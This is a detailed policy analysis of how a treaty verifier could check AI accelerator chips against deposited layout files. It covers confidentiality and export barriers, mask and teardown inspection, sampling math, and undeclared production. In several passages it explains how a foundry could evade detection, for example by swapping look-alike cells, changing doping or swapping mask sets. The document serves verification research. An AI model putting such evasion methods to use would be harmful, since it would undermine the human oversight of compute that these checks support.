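Alder must be free to hand over Tern's layout before it can put the file in escrow or bring it to a sealed room, but much of the file isn't Alder's. It contains blocks licensed from other companies, and its shapes follow Westmark's confidential rules. Several governments also control who may receive chip designs.

### The designer's circuits

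A competitor who obtained Tern's layout could reconstruct the circuit from the polygons. *ASSURE* (2020), a proposal for hiding designs from untrusted foundries, warns that a rogue foundry employee with the design files could do the same. Bloom and colleagues add that such an employee could copy the whole file for counterfeiters.

The competitor could learn much of this by buying a Tern and photographing it layer by layer, but only after the chip went on sale and with a well-equipped laboratory. The file would save that work and could arrive half a year or more earlier, so Alder would mainly lose its head start. Copying the chip outright would be harder. Bloom and colleagues consider stolen masks unlikely to be usable with another fab's technology. A layout drawn for Westmark's process has the same limitation, so a thief with access to a different process would have to extract the circuit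 and lay it out again.

Alder is normally free to show its own circuits to a verifier. Its intellectual property right in the layout doesn't prevent this, since the US chip protection act even lets other people reproduce a protected layout to analyse it. But the law protects a trade secret only while its owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret, so Alder would want the verifier to agree in writing to confidentiality before receiving anything.

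According to *ASSURE*, chip companies are also developing ways to add gates controlled by a key that the foundry never receives. A verifier with the layout of such a chip but not its key might be unable to tell how the chip would behave. The register would have to require the key too, so Alder would risk losing one more secret.

### The licensed blocks

Suppose Tern's memories come from a company called Larch. Companies that sell circuit blocks, such as Arm, Cadence and Synopsys, earn money from licences and a fee for each chip that contains a block, as Liu and colleagues explain. Larch may have sold the same memory to dozens of other designers, so a leak of Tern's file could damage its business with all of them. Such licences are rarely public, but they normally let the customer show the block to its foundry and hardly anyone else. Alder would probably breach its licence by depositing a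 readable copy, unless the licence allowed for verification.

A chip can contain design blocks from many owners. TSMC lists 40 companies in the alliance that supplies blocks for its processes, and the catalogue contains tens of thousands of blocks. Each company sells its blocks directly, so the foundry can't simply consent for all of them.

Even asking for consent could reveal confidential information. Liu and colleagues point out that a vendor can infer a customer's plans from the customer's specifications and adjust its prices. Larch already knows that Alder bought a licence, but it would also learn from a request to deposit Tern that the chip was about to go to the foundry and which of the licensed memories Alder had used.

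### Blocks the designer never receives

Alder may not even have Larch's layout. Some vendors give the customer only an abstract of a hard block and rely on the foundry to swap in the real layout, according to *A Survey on Split Manufacturing* (2020), a review of ways to divide a chip's production between foundries.

Europractice's *Prototyping & Fabrication Services* describes a variant in which a broker does the merging. Europractice, the broker, gives universities and small companies access to foundries. For chips made by the Taiwanese foundry UMC, it supplies designers with "front-end views" of memories from Faraday Technology for use while designing. Europractice receives a time-limited licence to generate the full layout at the tape-out deadline and then merges the memories into the design, so the complete file first exists at the broker.

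The same restriction can apply to standard cells. CMC Microsystems' *ARM Digital Standard Cell and IO Libraries for TSMC 0.18 µm CMOS* limits subscribers to using Arm's cells as black boxes, although they can run simulations with them. A designer under those terms might have little more than the positions of the cells and the wires between them.

These examples involve old processes and customers with little bargaining power. A company ordering thousands of wafers of accelerators could probably insist on the full layout, as Paris says designers typically do. A register that takes the commitment to a merged file from the foundry would have to accept one from a broker too. The register would also depend more on the foundry's copy, because a broker whose licence has expired might have no right to keep the merged file.

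Foundries can often tell whose blocks a chip contains. TSMC (2001) announced that it had begun reading ownership tags from a dedicated layer of the GDSII file, which it scans when it makes the masks. The tags let it report royalties and warn a customer about an outdated block before making the masks. With the customer's approval, it could also compile reports on how well each block was manufactured. TSMC still runs a version of this system and posts summaries on its customer portal of which blocks have gone into volume production.

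A verifier could use the tags to find out whose consent a deposit required, but a designer who wanted to hide a block's origin could delete its tag. The survey of split manufacturing notes, though, that software can easily recognise the small repeated cells from which vendors build memories.

### Why vendors may distrust encryption

Block vendors already have a way to let customers use a design without reading it. Under the IEEE 1735 standard, the vendor encrypts the code that describes the block, and the customer's design software decrypts it internally. The software needs a private key to do this, and since the customer has the software, they may be able to extract the key.

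In *How Not to Protect Your IP* (2021), Speith, Schweins and colleagues recovered the private keys from the tools of six companies: Intel, Xilinx, Cadence, Siemens, Microsemi and Lattice. They could then decrypt any design block meant for those tools, change it and encrypt it again. They argue that better cryptography cannot fix the underlying weakness as long as companies design chips the way they do now.

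The standard had other flaws. A University of Florida team found seven, The Hacker News (2017) reported. Some let an attacker use the design software as a "decryption oracle" by feeding it altered encrypted files and working out the contents from its responses. The CERT Coordination Center warned in *IEEE P1735 implementations may have weak cryptographic protections* (2017) that the worst flaws could expose an entire block.

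IEEE 1735 would not protect a deposited layout anyway, because it covers code and netlists, while a foundry needs readable polygons to make masks. But the same mistake could recur in an escrow if the agreed checking software contained a decryption key and ran on a machine that one side controlled. Larch would have good reason to ask where the keys were kept before accepting a promise that nobody could read its memory.

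### The foundry's process

Westmark gives designers its process design kit under a confidentiality agreement, and Tern's layout reveals part of what the kit contains. Anyone with the file, including a competing foundry, could measure the narrowest wires, the smallest gaps and the size of a memory cell, and infer many of Westmark's design rules from them. The layout doesn't show the temperatures, gases or etching recipes that Westmark needs to print those shapes reliably.

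Once a chip is on sale, laboratories can take it apart and measure the dimensions in its layout. The layout is therefore most sensitive when the process is new and no outsider has seen a chip made on it. Mask data is a bigger concern because it contains the foundry's optical corrections, and a large collection of it could help a competitor reconstruct the correction method.

Westmark also owes confidentiality to its customers. A foundry that serves competing designers needs each of them to trust that the others will never see its files. If a verifier's copy leaked, customers might blame Westmark even if it had done nothing wrong. Alder's consent would not be enough, because the kit belongs to Westmark and the memories belong to Larch.

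### Export controls and state secrets

Even if every company agreed, governments could still forbid the deposit. The United States applies export controls to advanced AI chips and to the technical data for developing or producing them. Sending Tern's readable layout to China would require a licence, and so would showing it to a Chinese citizen working for a verifier in the United States, unless that person was a permanent resident. A treaty body with Chinese staff could not receive the file until the US government changed its rules or issued a licence.

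Encryption helps only partly. Under US rules, sending encrypted data does not count as an export if the encryption meets a set standard, runs unbroken from sender to recipient, and nobody deliberately stores the data in Russia or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. This rules out a server in Shanghai, though one in Geneva might qualify. The rules also restrict passing on a key when the sender knows that it will give someone unauthorised access, which could rule out giving a Chinese official a share of a divided key without a specific exemption.

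A 2022 amendment to Taiwan's National Security Act set prison terms of five to twelve years for stealing or disclosing "national core key technologies" for the benefit of a foreign power. The government's list of these technologies includes manufacturing technology for processes of 14 nanometres and finer. It is uncertain whether the law would cover Tern's file, because a layout is not a manufacturing recipe, but Westmark's correction recipes would be much closer to what is on the list. South Korea requires companies to notify the government, or in some cases get its approval, before they export technologies on a similar list.

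China's 2021 Data Security Law forbids organisations to give data stored in China to foreign courts or law enforcement agencies without official approval. A treaty body might not count as either, but Beijing would probably want control over any transfer. Layouts from a Chinese foundry would also show how far it had advanced despite US export controls, which the Chinese government may want to hide even if the designer has no objection.

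### What happened when Washington asked for data

In September 2021, during a worldwide chip shortage, the US Commerce Department made a milder request of the chip industry. It sent chipmakers a questionnaire, due 8 November, about their processes, sales, stocks, order backlogs and the three largest customers for each product. It did not ask for designs. Answers were voluntary, but Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo warned that she could compel companies to answer if they did not cooperate.

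TSMC's general counsel, Sylvia Fang, said the company would not give away sensitive information, especially about customers. TSMC answered before the deadline and said it had disclosed no customer-specific data. Samsung said less in public, while the South Korean government raised its companies' concerns with Washington. Samsung also filed an answer, reportedly without customer information. Companies could mark their answers confidential, so outsiders cannot tell exactly what each one handed over.

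The department reported in January 2022 that it had received more than 150 responses without forcing anyone to answer. It found that the median stock of certain chips held by manufacturers that use them had fallen from 40 days' supply in 2019 to less than five in 2021. Incomplete data was good enough to diagnose a shortage, because a few missing customer names did not change the finding.

A tape-out register would not work with the same omissions. Westmark's separate filing has to name its customer, which TSMC declined to do. If Alder has declared Tern, Westmark's filing adds little to what the verifier knows. If Alder has not, the filing exposes the violation, but Westmark would be breaking its confidentiality agreement unless a law required it to report. The 2025 foundry due diligence rule suggests that requiring such reports can work, since foundries now have to report on some of their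 customers to BIS.

### What chemical and nuclear inspectors may see

The Chemical Weapons Convention lets inspectors into commercial chemical plants, so its drafters had to deal with trade secrets. Its confidentiality annex allows the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) to require only the minimum information it needs. Staff must sign secrecy agreements that last until five years after they leave. The OPCW must give a country at least 30 days' notice before clearing an employee to see confidential information about that country. Plans and photographs that inspectors need only for a particular plant can stay locked up there.

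During one of the convention's challenge inspections, the inspected country may remove sensitive papers, cover equipment and log off computers. It may also ask inspectors to test samples only for the presence or absence of chemicals that the convention lists. Those test results are similar to the slip of answers from the sealed room, but chemists have a defined list to test for, and a forbidden chip function may take different forms in different designs.

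Nuclear inspectors work under similar limits. The Additional Protocol, a model agreement that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) adopted in 1997 to widen its inspectors' access, allows limits on that access ("managed access") to protect commercially sensitive information, among other things. These limits must not stop inspectors from giving credible assurance that a site has no undeclared nuclear material or activities. The protocol also requires the agency to protect commercial and industrial secrets and to have procedures for handling breaches.

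An older IAEA rule fits chip layouts better. Under the standard safeguards agreement from the early 1970s, a country can ask inspectors to examine especially sensitive design information on the country's own premises. The country does not have to send the information to the agency but must keep it available for further examination. Alder could likewise keep Tern's layout in its own vault, and a commitment held at the register would prevent Alder from replacing the file between visits.

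Secrecy claims can also cause suspicion. In 2004, Brazil refused to give IAEA inspectors a full view of the centrifuges at its Resende enrichment plant, saying it was protecting its technology. Some outside experts suspected it was hiding the origin of the design. The two sides eventually agreed on limited access. A designer who refused to open a tile, saying it contained a licensed block, would cause the same difficulty, since an honest designer and a cheat could give the same reason.

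Harack, Trager and colleagues call the general problem the "transparency-security tradeoff" in *Verification for International AI Governance*. Inspectors who visit a sensitive site may notice more than they came to check, even unintentionally. They are optimistic about visits to data centres, because a person walking through one sees little beyond the building and its equipment. A layout file reveals much more. An expert looking for one circuit can see whatever surrounds it, and someone who leaves with a copy has everything in it.

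The OPCW's best-known confidentiality breach involved an internal assessment of the alleged chemical attack in Douma, Syria, not a company's secrets. After the assessment became public, an independent investigation found in 2020 that two former inspectors had broken confidentiality rules. The leak shows that secrecy agreements can fail when staff strongly disagree with their organisation. Trade secrets create a different temptation, because somebody may be willing to pay for them.

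### Getting consent, or doing without it

The most direct remedy is a law that overrides confidentiality agreements. Many such agreements already permit disclosures that the law requires, so a statute might let Alder deposit Tern without breaking its contract with Larch. But a treaty normally binds governments rather than companies, and the owners may be in different countries. If Alder were American, Larch British and Westmark Taiwanese, all three governments would need matching laws. They would also have to amend their export controls, because overriding the contracts would not by itself make it legal to export the file.

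Owners of the trade secrets might demand compensation. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), a case about pesticide data, the US Supreme Court held that trade secrets can be property, so the government may have to pay for disclosing them. A company had no such claim if it submitted data knowing how the government might use it, in return for permission to sell its product. A register that published its terms before designers filed would therefore be less exposed to such claims than one that demanded old files.

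Consent clauses in licences would be slower but less contentious. Larch could agree in advance that its customers may deposit its blocks and that a verifier may inspect them under stated conditions. Foundries could speed this up by requiring the clause. If Westmark made it a condition for joining its catalogue, that policy would eventually cover most of the blocks its customers use. The clause would also remove the need to ask Larch about each chip, which would keep Alder's schedule private. It would not cover licences signed earlier, and a vendor with an essential block could refuse it or demand a high price.

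Under separate deposits, Larch would supply its own blocks and Alder would supply everything else. Neither company would have to give the other's secrets to the verifier, and Larch could deposit a fixed block once for all its customers. A single deposit would not work for many memories, because software generates a different layout for each size a customer orders. Larch would have to deposit those at every tape-out.

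If the companies deposit their parts separately, Westmark would also have to commit to the merged layout, and the verifier would check that it contained exactly the deposited parts. Alder's wires may run directly over Larch's memory, so opening one tile on every layer could require both companies' consent. If either could refuse, the tile would be useless as a random check. Both should therefore consent when they deposit their parts, rather than when the verifier wants to look.

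Withholding layers, as the layout registries allow, works poorly for a verifier, who cannot count the transistors without the layers that form them and would find it hard to tell what they do without the wiring. Withholding the wiring also hides less than an owner might hope. *A Survey on Split Manufacturing* describes how an attacker with only the lower layers could start by picking out memories and analogue blocks. Alder could more safely withhold areas that are irrelevant to the question, if the verifier could be sure that they were irrelevant.

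Liability for leaks would give the verifier a reason to be careful, but under the Chemical Weapons Convention the OPCW is not liable for breaches of confidentiality by its staff. Its director-general can discipline them and, in serious cases, waive their immunity from prosecution. The United States partly made up for this by letting companies sue the US government over certain losses from inspections. A chip agreement could copy this, with each government compensating its own companies. An international body could hardly pay such compensation itself, since a budget like the OPCW's, roughly €80 million a year, would cover a few advanced mask sets but not the lost sales of a leading accelerator.

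Alder would also have to prove where the leak came from, which would be difficult because Westmark and perhaps a mask shop have copies too. The verifier's copy could carry a hidden mark in its geometry, but then it would no longer match the commitment. A mark in the file's metadata would leave the shapes unchanged, but a careful thief would remove it. The verifier should have to keep a reliable log of who opened the file, which would be more useful than either mark.

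### A store worth robbing

A break-in at a central store of readable layouts could hurt competing designers, their suppliers and several foundries at once. Intelligence agencies already target verification bodies. In April 2018, Dutch authorities caught four Russian military intelligence officers near the OPCW's headquarters in The Hague with equipment for breaking into its wireless network. In 2012, hackers published contact details for nuclear experts that they had stolen from an old IAEA server.

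Foundries already hold such stores and suffer thefts. Bloom and colleagues call the fab a natural place for theft because so many designs collect there. *TSMC most definitely has a golden record of all AI chips*, by nacicankaya, recounts that Taiwanese authorities detained three people in August 2025, including current and former TSMC employees, over the alleged theft of secrets about the company's 2-nanometre process. Investigators found that they had photographed more than 1,000 confidential images from screens. This existing risk does not justify another store, since each extra copy gives thieves another place to try. A treaty store would also combine files from rival foundries, and some of its staff might work for the governments most interested in stealing them.

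A stronger reply is that the verifier can rely on commitments for most designs, while inspectors look at selected parts of the layouts on site, as the IAEA does with sensitive design information. The register would then hold very little geometry to steal. Any encrypted copies of high-risk designs could be split among several sites, so one break-in would not yield a whole layout.

Even a register without layouts would contain the declaration forms, which companies would file long before their chips went on sale. Together, the forms would be a product roadmap for the whole industry, valuable to competitors and to anyone trading chip companies' shares. The verifier needs to read the forms, so it can't replace them with commitments, but it could let each employee see only a few companies' forms.

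Filing dates need protection too. nacicankaya proposes that TSMC commit to its records of individual chips by publishing only a new top hash for each batch, without revealing the batch's size. A tape-out register could publish its updates in the same way, on a fixed schedule, so that competitors could not tell when or whether Alder had filed.

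## How would anyone know that the chips match the deposited file?

A deposited layout helps only if the verifier can tell whether Westmark made Tern from it. The verifier can check the masks before production or take finished chips apart afterwards. Mask shops already routinely compare masks with design data for quality control. Comparing a chip with its layout is slower and destroys the chip, and most published work on this concerns manufacturing processes far older than Tern's.

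### Comparing masks with the design data

A flaw on a mask can appear on every chip printed from it, so mask shops inspect masks for flaws before shipping them. Lasertec's *MATRICS X712 Series*, which describes one of the machines they use, defines "die-to-database" inspection as comparing the mask's pattern with its design data and treating any difference as a defect. Fabs also inspect masks on arrival and at intervals afterwards, so a verifier could attend one of these routine inspections.

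That machine serves older processes. *Actinic patterned mask die-to-database inspection for High-NA EUV lithography* (Todoroki, Hanamoto and colleagues, 2024) describes a Lasertec machine for inspecting EUV masks. It uses the same 13.5-nanometre wavelength as the lithography machine, so it can detect the flaws that would affect printing. In the newest version, a machine-learning model generates the reference picture so that ordinary roughness along the edges of shapes doesn't set off alarms. A verifier would want to know who trained the model and on what data, because a model that ignores roughness might also ignore a small deliberate change.

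The Teron machines that SPTS lists for mask shops also handle curved shapes, so the industry's move towards curves need not stop this kind of inspection, even if it spoils the comparison between the designer's layout and the mask data.

Mask inspection only shows that the mask matches the data sent to the mask writer, so the verifier must also compare that data with Alder's deposit. It could do this with the subtraction method that Freescale engineers described in Design & Reuse. Their software first enlarges the layout fourfold, because the patterns on a mask are four times the size of the patterns printed on the wafer.

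Checking masks has large advantages. Tern needs perhaps 80 of them, inspection leaves them intact, and the verifier gets the result before Westmark starts a wafer. But Westmark could show the verifier one set of masks and print with another. Mask shops also repair masks, so the verifier would have to see the inspection that follows the last repair.

The machines also flag many harmless differences. A 2026 abstract from EUV Litho, which organises workshops on EUV lithography, warns of a growing gap between the defects that inspection can detect and the defects that matter. Westmark's own staff would have to decide which alarms to dismiss.

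### Taking a chip apart

Inspecting finished chips avoids the problem of swapped masks. *SoK* describes how laboratories do this. They remove the package with acid, or mill off the metal lid if several dies share one package. They often cut one chip across to measure how thick each layer is. They remove another chip's layers one at a time by etching, polishing or bombarding the surface with ions, and photograph each layer with an electron microscope. Each picture covers only a small area, so software stitches thousands of overlapping pictures together, aligns the layers, and marks the wires, transistors and vias (the vertical connections between layers).

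Someone who wanted to understand an unknown chip would then have to work out what the circuit does. A verifier with the layout can skip that step and compare shapes, but the physical work is just as delicate. *Advanced Physical Analysis of Integrated Circuits for Tampering Detection* notes that some layers are only tens of nanometres thick, which makes them hard to remove evenly. If the laboratory polishes too far, it permanently loses part of the next layer. *SoK* concludes that a perfect result takes several samples of the same chip.

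In *Integrated flow for reverse engineering of nanoscale technologies* (2019), Bernhard Lippmann of the chipmaker Infineon and his colleagues extracted a layout from large-area images and calculated the error between it and the known GDS file. They also recovered a circuit for elliptic-curve encryption from the layout and divided it into blocks. The paper deals with processes of 45 nanometres and finer. *Verification of physical designs using an integrated reverse engineering flow* (2020) developed this work into a way of verifying chips and proposed classifying malicious changes by how much they alter the layout. Another paper, *Verification of Physical Chip Layouts Using GDSII Design Data* (2019), presented an algorithm for the comparison and tested it on 40-nanometre layers.

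The error that Lippmann, Bette and colleagues measured in *Physical and Functional Reverse Engineering Challenges for Advanced Semiconductor Solutions* is present even when the foundry is honest, so a change smaller than the usual error would look to a verifier like an imaging mistake. They then tried the process on a design that contained experimental hardware Trojans, which are malicious changes to a circuit.

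### Looking for planted changes

In *Red Team vs. Blue Team*, Puschner, Moos and colleagues (2023) measured how many small changes such a comparison finds. They used four chips that Moos had designed during his doctorate, one each on 90-, 65-, 40- and 28-nanometre processes. The researchers could not alter the finished chips, so they altered the design files (Ruhr University Bochum, *Detecting manipulations in microchips*). A "red team" made ten changes to each file, and a "blue team" had to find them without knowing what or where they were.

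In four of the ten places, the altered file showed a filler cell, which only occupies empty space, where the chip had a working logic cell. In the other six, the file named the wrong kind of logic cell. The blue team milled and etched away the silicon from the back of each chip to reach the bottom layer, then photographed that layer. Software looked for added logic by checking for vias where the file showed filler, and for replaced cells by comparing each cell with another that had the same label.

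| | 90 nm | 65 nm | 40 nm | 28 nm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cells on the chip, including filler | 453,850 | 571,060 | 917,819 | 1,467,851 |
| Area examined (mm²) | 2.09 | 1.85 | 1.05 | 0.96 |
| Added cells found | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| Replaced cells found | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 3 of 6 |
| False alarms | 136 | 6 | 15 | 360 |
| Imaging time (hours) | 34 | 23 | 53 | 36 |
| Computing time (hours) | 2 | 3 | 5 | 4 |

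The blue team found 37 of the 40 changes, and all three misses were on the 28-nanometre chip. Dust or debris caused 161 of the 517 false alarms. According to Ruhr University Bochum, a single speck or hair could cover a whole row of cells on the 28-nanometre chip. A cleaner room and a microscope built for chips would probably have improved the result.

These figures are encouraging, but the sample is small. Three out of six is compatible with a true detection rate between about 12 and 88 percent. The red team also chose its changes at random, whereas a cheat would choose ones that are hard to see. Because the blue team photographed only the bottom layer, the test did not cover a foundry that leaves every cell in place and changes the wiring above.

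The comparison between cells would also fail to detect a foundry replacing every cell of one type in the same way. The software took its reference picture of each cell type from the chip itself, so the replaced cells would still match one another. Reference pictures made from the foundry's cell library would reveal the replacement, provided that the foundry supplied the true library.

### Cells that look alike

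The misses at 28 nanometres might have come from poor images or from cells with similar designs. Dorschel and colleagues reanalysed the same images to find out which. They reduced each cell to the positions of its vias, combined up to 50 examples of each cell type, and kept only the vias that appeared in most of them. This removed nearly all the noise, so any remaining resemblance between cell types had to come from their designs.

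The method from Dorschel and colleagues found all 24 replaced cells, including the three that Puschner and colleagues had missed. It cut false alarms for replaced cells from 343 to 91 at 28 nanometres, but raised them from 6 to more than 5,000 at 65 nanometres because the software misidentified bright spots in the images as vias. The older method works better on such images, so Dorschel and colleagues recommend using both.

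Dorschel and colleagues then compared every pair of cell types that have the same width but different functions. One pair at 90 nanometres, one at 40 and five at 28 had identical via patterns. In most of these pairs, one cell gives the opposite output of the other, as with an inverter and a buffer. Cleaning or sharpening this kind of image would not distinguish the cells in these pairs. They expect the problem to get worse on finer processes, although they had data from only one 28-nanometre library.

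They altered the layout of a small open-source processor to show what an attacker could do with such pairs. Swapping two cells in the 28-nanometre version made the processor treat all software as fully privileged. They did not manufacture the altered chip. If a security block on Tern contained a similar check, a foundry could disable that check with a change that the back-side images would not show.

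Designers can avoid this by leaving out the confusable cell types. When Dorschel and colleagues laid out the 28-nanometre processor again without the nine types, its area grew by only 0.013 percent and its power use by 0.022 percent. A register could ban such cells from any block the verifier needs to check. The foundry could still put a banned cell on the chip, but that cell would no longer resemble the one that belongs there.

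Mask inspection would also help. Comparing every mask with data derived from Alder's deposit should reveal the swap, because two cells with different functions must differ on at least one layer of the layout, even if their vias look the same from behind.

Neither check would catch everything a foundry could do. Dorschel and colleagues consider only attackers who swap one library cell for another. A foundry can also alter a circuit by changing the doping, the impurities that make silicon conduct, and this can leave no obvious trace in ordinary images. Some electron-microscope methods show doping, but using them across a whole die would be costly and difficult.

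### How far this reaches towards current processes

Tern's 5-nanometre process makes FinFETs, which are transistors built on raised fins. The newest processes make gate-all-around transistors, in which the gate surrounds the channel. *SoK* found 40 publications on chip imaging that name the process they studied. Most covered flat transistors from 180- to 28-nanometre processes, four covered FinFETs, and none covered gate-all-around transistors. *SoK* concludes that nobody can properly verify chips from current processes.

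That judgement is about public research. *SoK* also notes that the equipment costs millions of dollars and that practical use is concentrated in national security and supply-chain work, so government laboratories may be well ahead of published research. But a treaty needs methods that both sides can examine, and even published methods are difficult to check. *SoK*'s reviewers tried to repeat the work behind all 30 sets of published tools and data they found, and could reproduce the key results of only seven.

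Chip size is as much of an obstacle as resolution. At the speed of the 28-nanometre test, one microscope would need about two and a half years to photograph a single layer of Tern, and its pixels would probably be too coarse for a 5-nanometre process. With one-nanometre pixels and two microseconds on each, the layer would take 38 years. Machines with many parallel beams would be faster, but even they could not photograph all 80 layers of a large accelerator as a routine check.

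The verifier could instead photograph only a few of the tiles in Alder's hash tree. At that pixel size, photographing one tile on one layer would take two weeks if Alder divided each layer into 1,000 tiles, but only about 20 minutes if it used a million. Photographing the same small tile on all 80 layers would take 27 hours. Alder therefore has a strong reason to choose small tiles.

### How many chips to open

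Suppose a share *f* of the chips labelled as Tern does not match the deposited file. A randomly chosen chip then matches with probability 1 − *f*. If the verifier opens *n* chips chosen at random, all of them match with probability (1 − *f*)<sup>n</sup>, so the chance of finding at least one that doesn't is 1 − (1 − *f*)<sup>n</sup>.

| Share of chips that depart from the file | Chips to open for 95 percent confidence |
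|---|---|
| 50% | 5 |
| 10% | 29 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

If a small share *f* of the chips is wrong, the verifier has to open roughly 3/*f* chips to be 95 percent sure of finding at least one wrong chip. This number hardly depends on the total, as long as the verifier opens only a small part of it. Tern's output is 63,000 chips a month, so 1 percent is 630 chips, equivalent to about 450 H100s. The MIRI draft's threshold is much lower, at 16 H100s, or about 23 Terns. To be 95 percent sure of finding at least one of 23 wrong chips in a month's output, the verifier would have to destroy more than a tenth of that output.

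Wrong chips come in groups, however, because a mask prints the same pattern every time. Foundries usually process wafers in lots of 25, so 1,000 wafers a month make 40 lots. If Westmark used different masks for one lot, a verifier who opened 40 chips chosen at random from the month's output would have a 64 percent chance of including one from that lot, and would need to open 119 to reach 95 percent. If the verifier instead opened one chip from each lot, 40 chips would be certain to include a wrong one.

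Sampling by mask set takes even fewer chips. If the verifier knew that one set had printed all 40 lots, one successful teardown would cover the month, with two or three spare chips in case the laboratory damaged the first. When Westmark replaced a worn mask, the verifier would only have to check the layer that mask prints.

These savings depend on knowing which lot and which masks each chip came from, and that information comes from Westmark. If Westmark mixed the wrong chips evenly among all the lots and falsified the records, opening one chip per lot would be no better than a random sample, with its 64 percent chance. A foundry could also change a mask partway through a lot. The verifier should therefore open some chips at random as well, and choose them itself from the finished stock. (It can't sample chips that never reach the stock it is shown.)

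Small chips need one more precaution because a mask holds several of them, and one could differ from the others. A mask has room for about six phone processors measuring 10 by 10 millimetres, whereas Tern is so large that each exposure prints only one. A single teardown would probably miss the chip that differs, but mask shops can check for it with "die-to-die" inspection, which compares neighbouring chips on the same mask.

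The formula also assumes that a teardown always reveals a wrong chip. If it did so only half the time, the verifier would need 598 chips instead of 299 to detect a 1 percent share. That calculation works when dust or a bad polish causes the misses, because those faults vary from chip to chip. It fails for Dorschel and colleagues' identical-looking cells, which the verifier would miss on every chip.

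### How close a match is close enough

Even when a foundry follows a layout faithfully, the chip does not match it exactly. Corners come out rounded, line widths vary, and foundries often add small patches of unconnected metal to keep the layers flat. Every foundry would fail a check that treated any difference as a violation. Counting the pixels that differ isn't much better, because a thousand pixels along a rough edge may change nothing while a few in the wrong place can join two wires. *SoK* mentions a more suitable measure, which counts only electrically significant differences, though few researchers have adopted it. Under such a measure, added metal that touched nothing would not count.

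How closely a chip must match the file depends on what the verifier wants to know. A verifier counting accelerators needs to recognise Tern and to notice when a chip sold as Tern is something else, which is comparatively easy. The back-side comparison at 28 nanometres wrongly flagged about 0.02 percent of the cells on a chip that matched its file, whereas a different design would have the wrong cell almost everywhere. The verifier could reject chips with more than 5 percent of their cells flagged and hardly ever be mistaken. The size of the die and the position of the large memories would settle many cases without an electron microscope.

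One or two random tiles would be enough for this purpose, since a different design would differ from the deposit in nearly every tile. The verifier should also compare the chip with the right version of the file. A Tern made before the wiring fix would differ from the amended layout on two layers, but that isn't a violation if Alder had registered both versions.

A small hidden change is hard to rule out by sampling. The sampling formula applies to tiles as well as chips, with *f* as the share of tiles altered. If a hidden circuit occupies one of a million tiles, opening 100 random tiles has a one in 10,000 chance of finding it. An attacker who swaps two cells would need only a small fraction of one such tile.

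Examining the whole chip would instead produce too many false alarms to check reliably. At the rate of the 28-nanometre test, a die of Tern's size would give about 225,000. Dorschel and colleagues' method would give 57,000 for replaced cells alone. An analyst who spent a minute on each of those 57,000 would need almost 950 hours, and might well dismiss the one genuine alarm.

Required features lie between these extremes. If Tern's security block covers 0.2 square millimetres, the verifier can examine all of it. At the same rates, the verifier would get about 75 false alarms. Experts could check these by hand, along with the block's connections to the rest of the chip. This could give real assurance about the block on an older process, but nobody has published a test on Tern's process that shows how many changes the experts would miss.

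An agreement should state in advance which of these matches it requires. If it requires only a match on the design's identity, a chip with a hidden change could pass, so the verifier should not describe a passing chip as free of tampering.

### Confirming a finding after the chip is gone

A teardown destroys the chip that would prove a violation. If an American laboratory reported that a Chinese accelerator did not match its deposited file, China could reply that the laboratory had damaged the chip, opened the wrong one or faked the images, and the layers removed during the teardown would no longer exist for anyone to check.

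The simplest safeguard is to take several chips from the same wafer at once. One laboratory opens one chip, and the others stay under both sides' seals. If either side disputes the result, a second laboratory opens another chip while both sides watch. Chemical weapons inspectors follow a similar rule that at least two laboratories must analyse any sample that leaves the site. This works for chips because a forbidden pattern on a mask should appear on every chip printed from it. If only the first chip shows the discrepancy, either the laboratory made a mistake or someone swapped a single chip, and the verifier would have to open more chips to find out which.

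Both sides could also photograph each layer before anyone removes it. A picture alone proves little, because software can generate realistic chip images from layout files, as researchers do to train recognition programs. The microscope's operators should therefore hash every image as they take it and give both sides the hashes. The hashes would reveal later changes to an image, but not whether the microscope itself produced a false one, so each side might insist on bringing its own microscope.

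Stored images let others repeat the analysis. Puschner and colleagues published images of all four chips and simplified design files in *Back-Side SEM Images and Respective Modified GDSII Chip Designs*, and the team also released its software. This let Dorschel and colleagues find the three missed changes years later without examining the chips again. Half of Dorschel's group had worked on the original experiment, so the group was not fully independent, but anyone else could do the same analysis.

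The simplified files contain only each cell's outline and an anonymous label, not the shapes inside. They were enough to find most of the changes, so Alder might be able to give a second laboratory much less than its full layout. The pictures are a greater concern, because a full set covering every layer would reveal as much as the deposited file. The laboratories would have to store them as securely as that file, or photograph only the tiles they had agreed to open.

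X-ray imaging could avoid destroying the chip. *Accelerated deep self-supervised ptycho-laminography for three-dimensional nanoscale imaging of integrated circuits* (2023) describes scanning a 16-nanometre chip at the Swiss Light Source, a synchrotron (a particle accelerator that produces very bright X-rays). The most detailed reconstruction used 2,000 scans and had three-dimensional pixels about 27 nanometres wide, but it remained ambiguous in the vertical direction. Pixels of that size are also too coarse to reliably separate the closest wires on Tern's process.

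Finer X-ray images are possible. *Design of a 3000-pixel transition-edge sensor x-ray spectrometer for microcircuit tomography* (2022) cites work at a scale of about 10 nanometres, but says this needs an X-ray source typically available only at a synchrotron. The paper's own project is a tabletop instrument, and one use it gives for such imaging is checking chips from outside suppliers for unwanted structures. According to *Using a 4-megapixel hybrid photon counting detector* (2026), the chip industry has no great option for fast, non-destructive in-house imaging at resolutions finer than 500 nanometres.

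For now, X-rays are best kept for disputes. Two governments could send one sealed chip to a synchrotron in a neutral country, scan the suspicious area, and keep the chip in case either wanted to scan it again. If the scan was inconclusive, they could still open the chip together.

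## How would production from an undeclared design be noticed?

The checks on masks and chips all start from a deposited file. Suppose Alder designs a second accelerator, Skua, and registers nothing. The verifier then has no form to test and no layout to compare with a chip, so it has to notice that production is happening.

Baker's appendix to *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* lists three ways to make AI chips in secret. A declared plant could under-report what its declared machines produce or run undeclared machines, or someone could build a secret plant. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, consider a secret plant infeasible today for frontier AI chips because it would be too large and complex. A cheat would therefore do better to make Skua in a plant the verifier already knows, on machines it has already counted. Koopmanschap and Barten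 expect that tracking every new AI chip from fabrication onwards would be enough to control new chips, but this tracking would miss any chip the plant never recorded.

### Who could refuse the work

If Westmark is an independent foundry, Alder cannot make Skua without its help. Westmark would see that the order had no registration number and could refuse it. Accepting the order would put Westmark's business with every other customer at risk. If Westmark buys its masks from an outside mask shop, that shop could also refuse or report the job.

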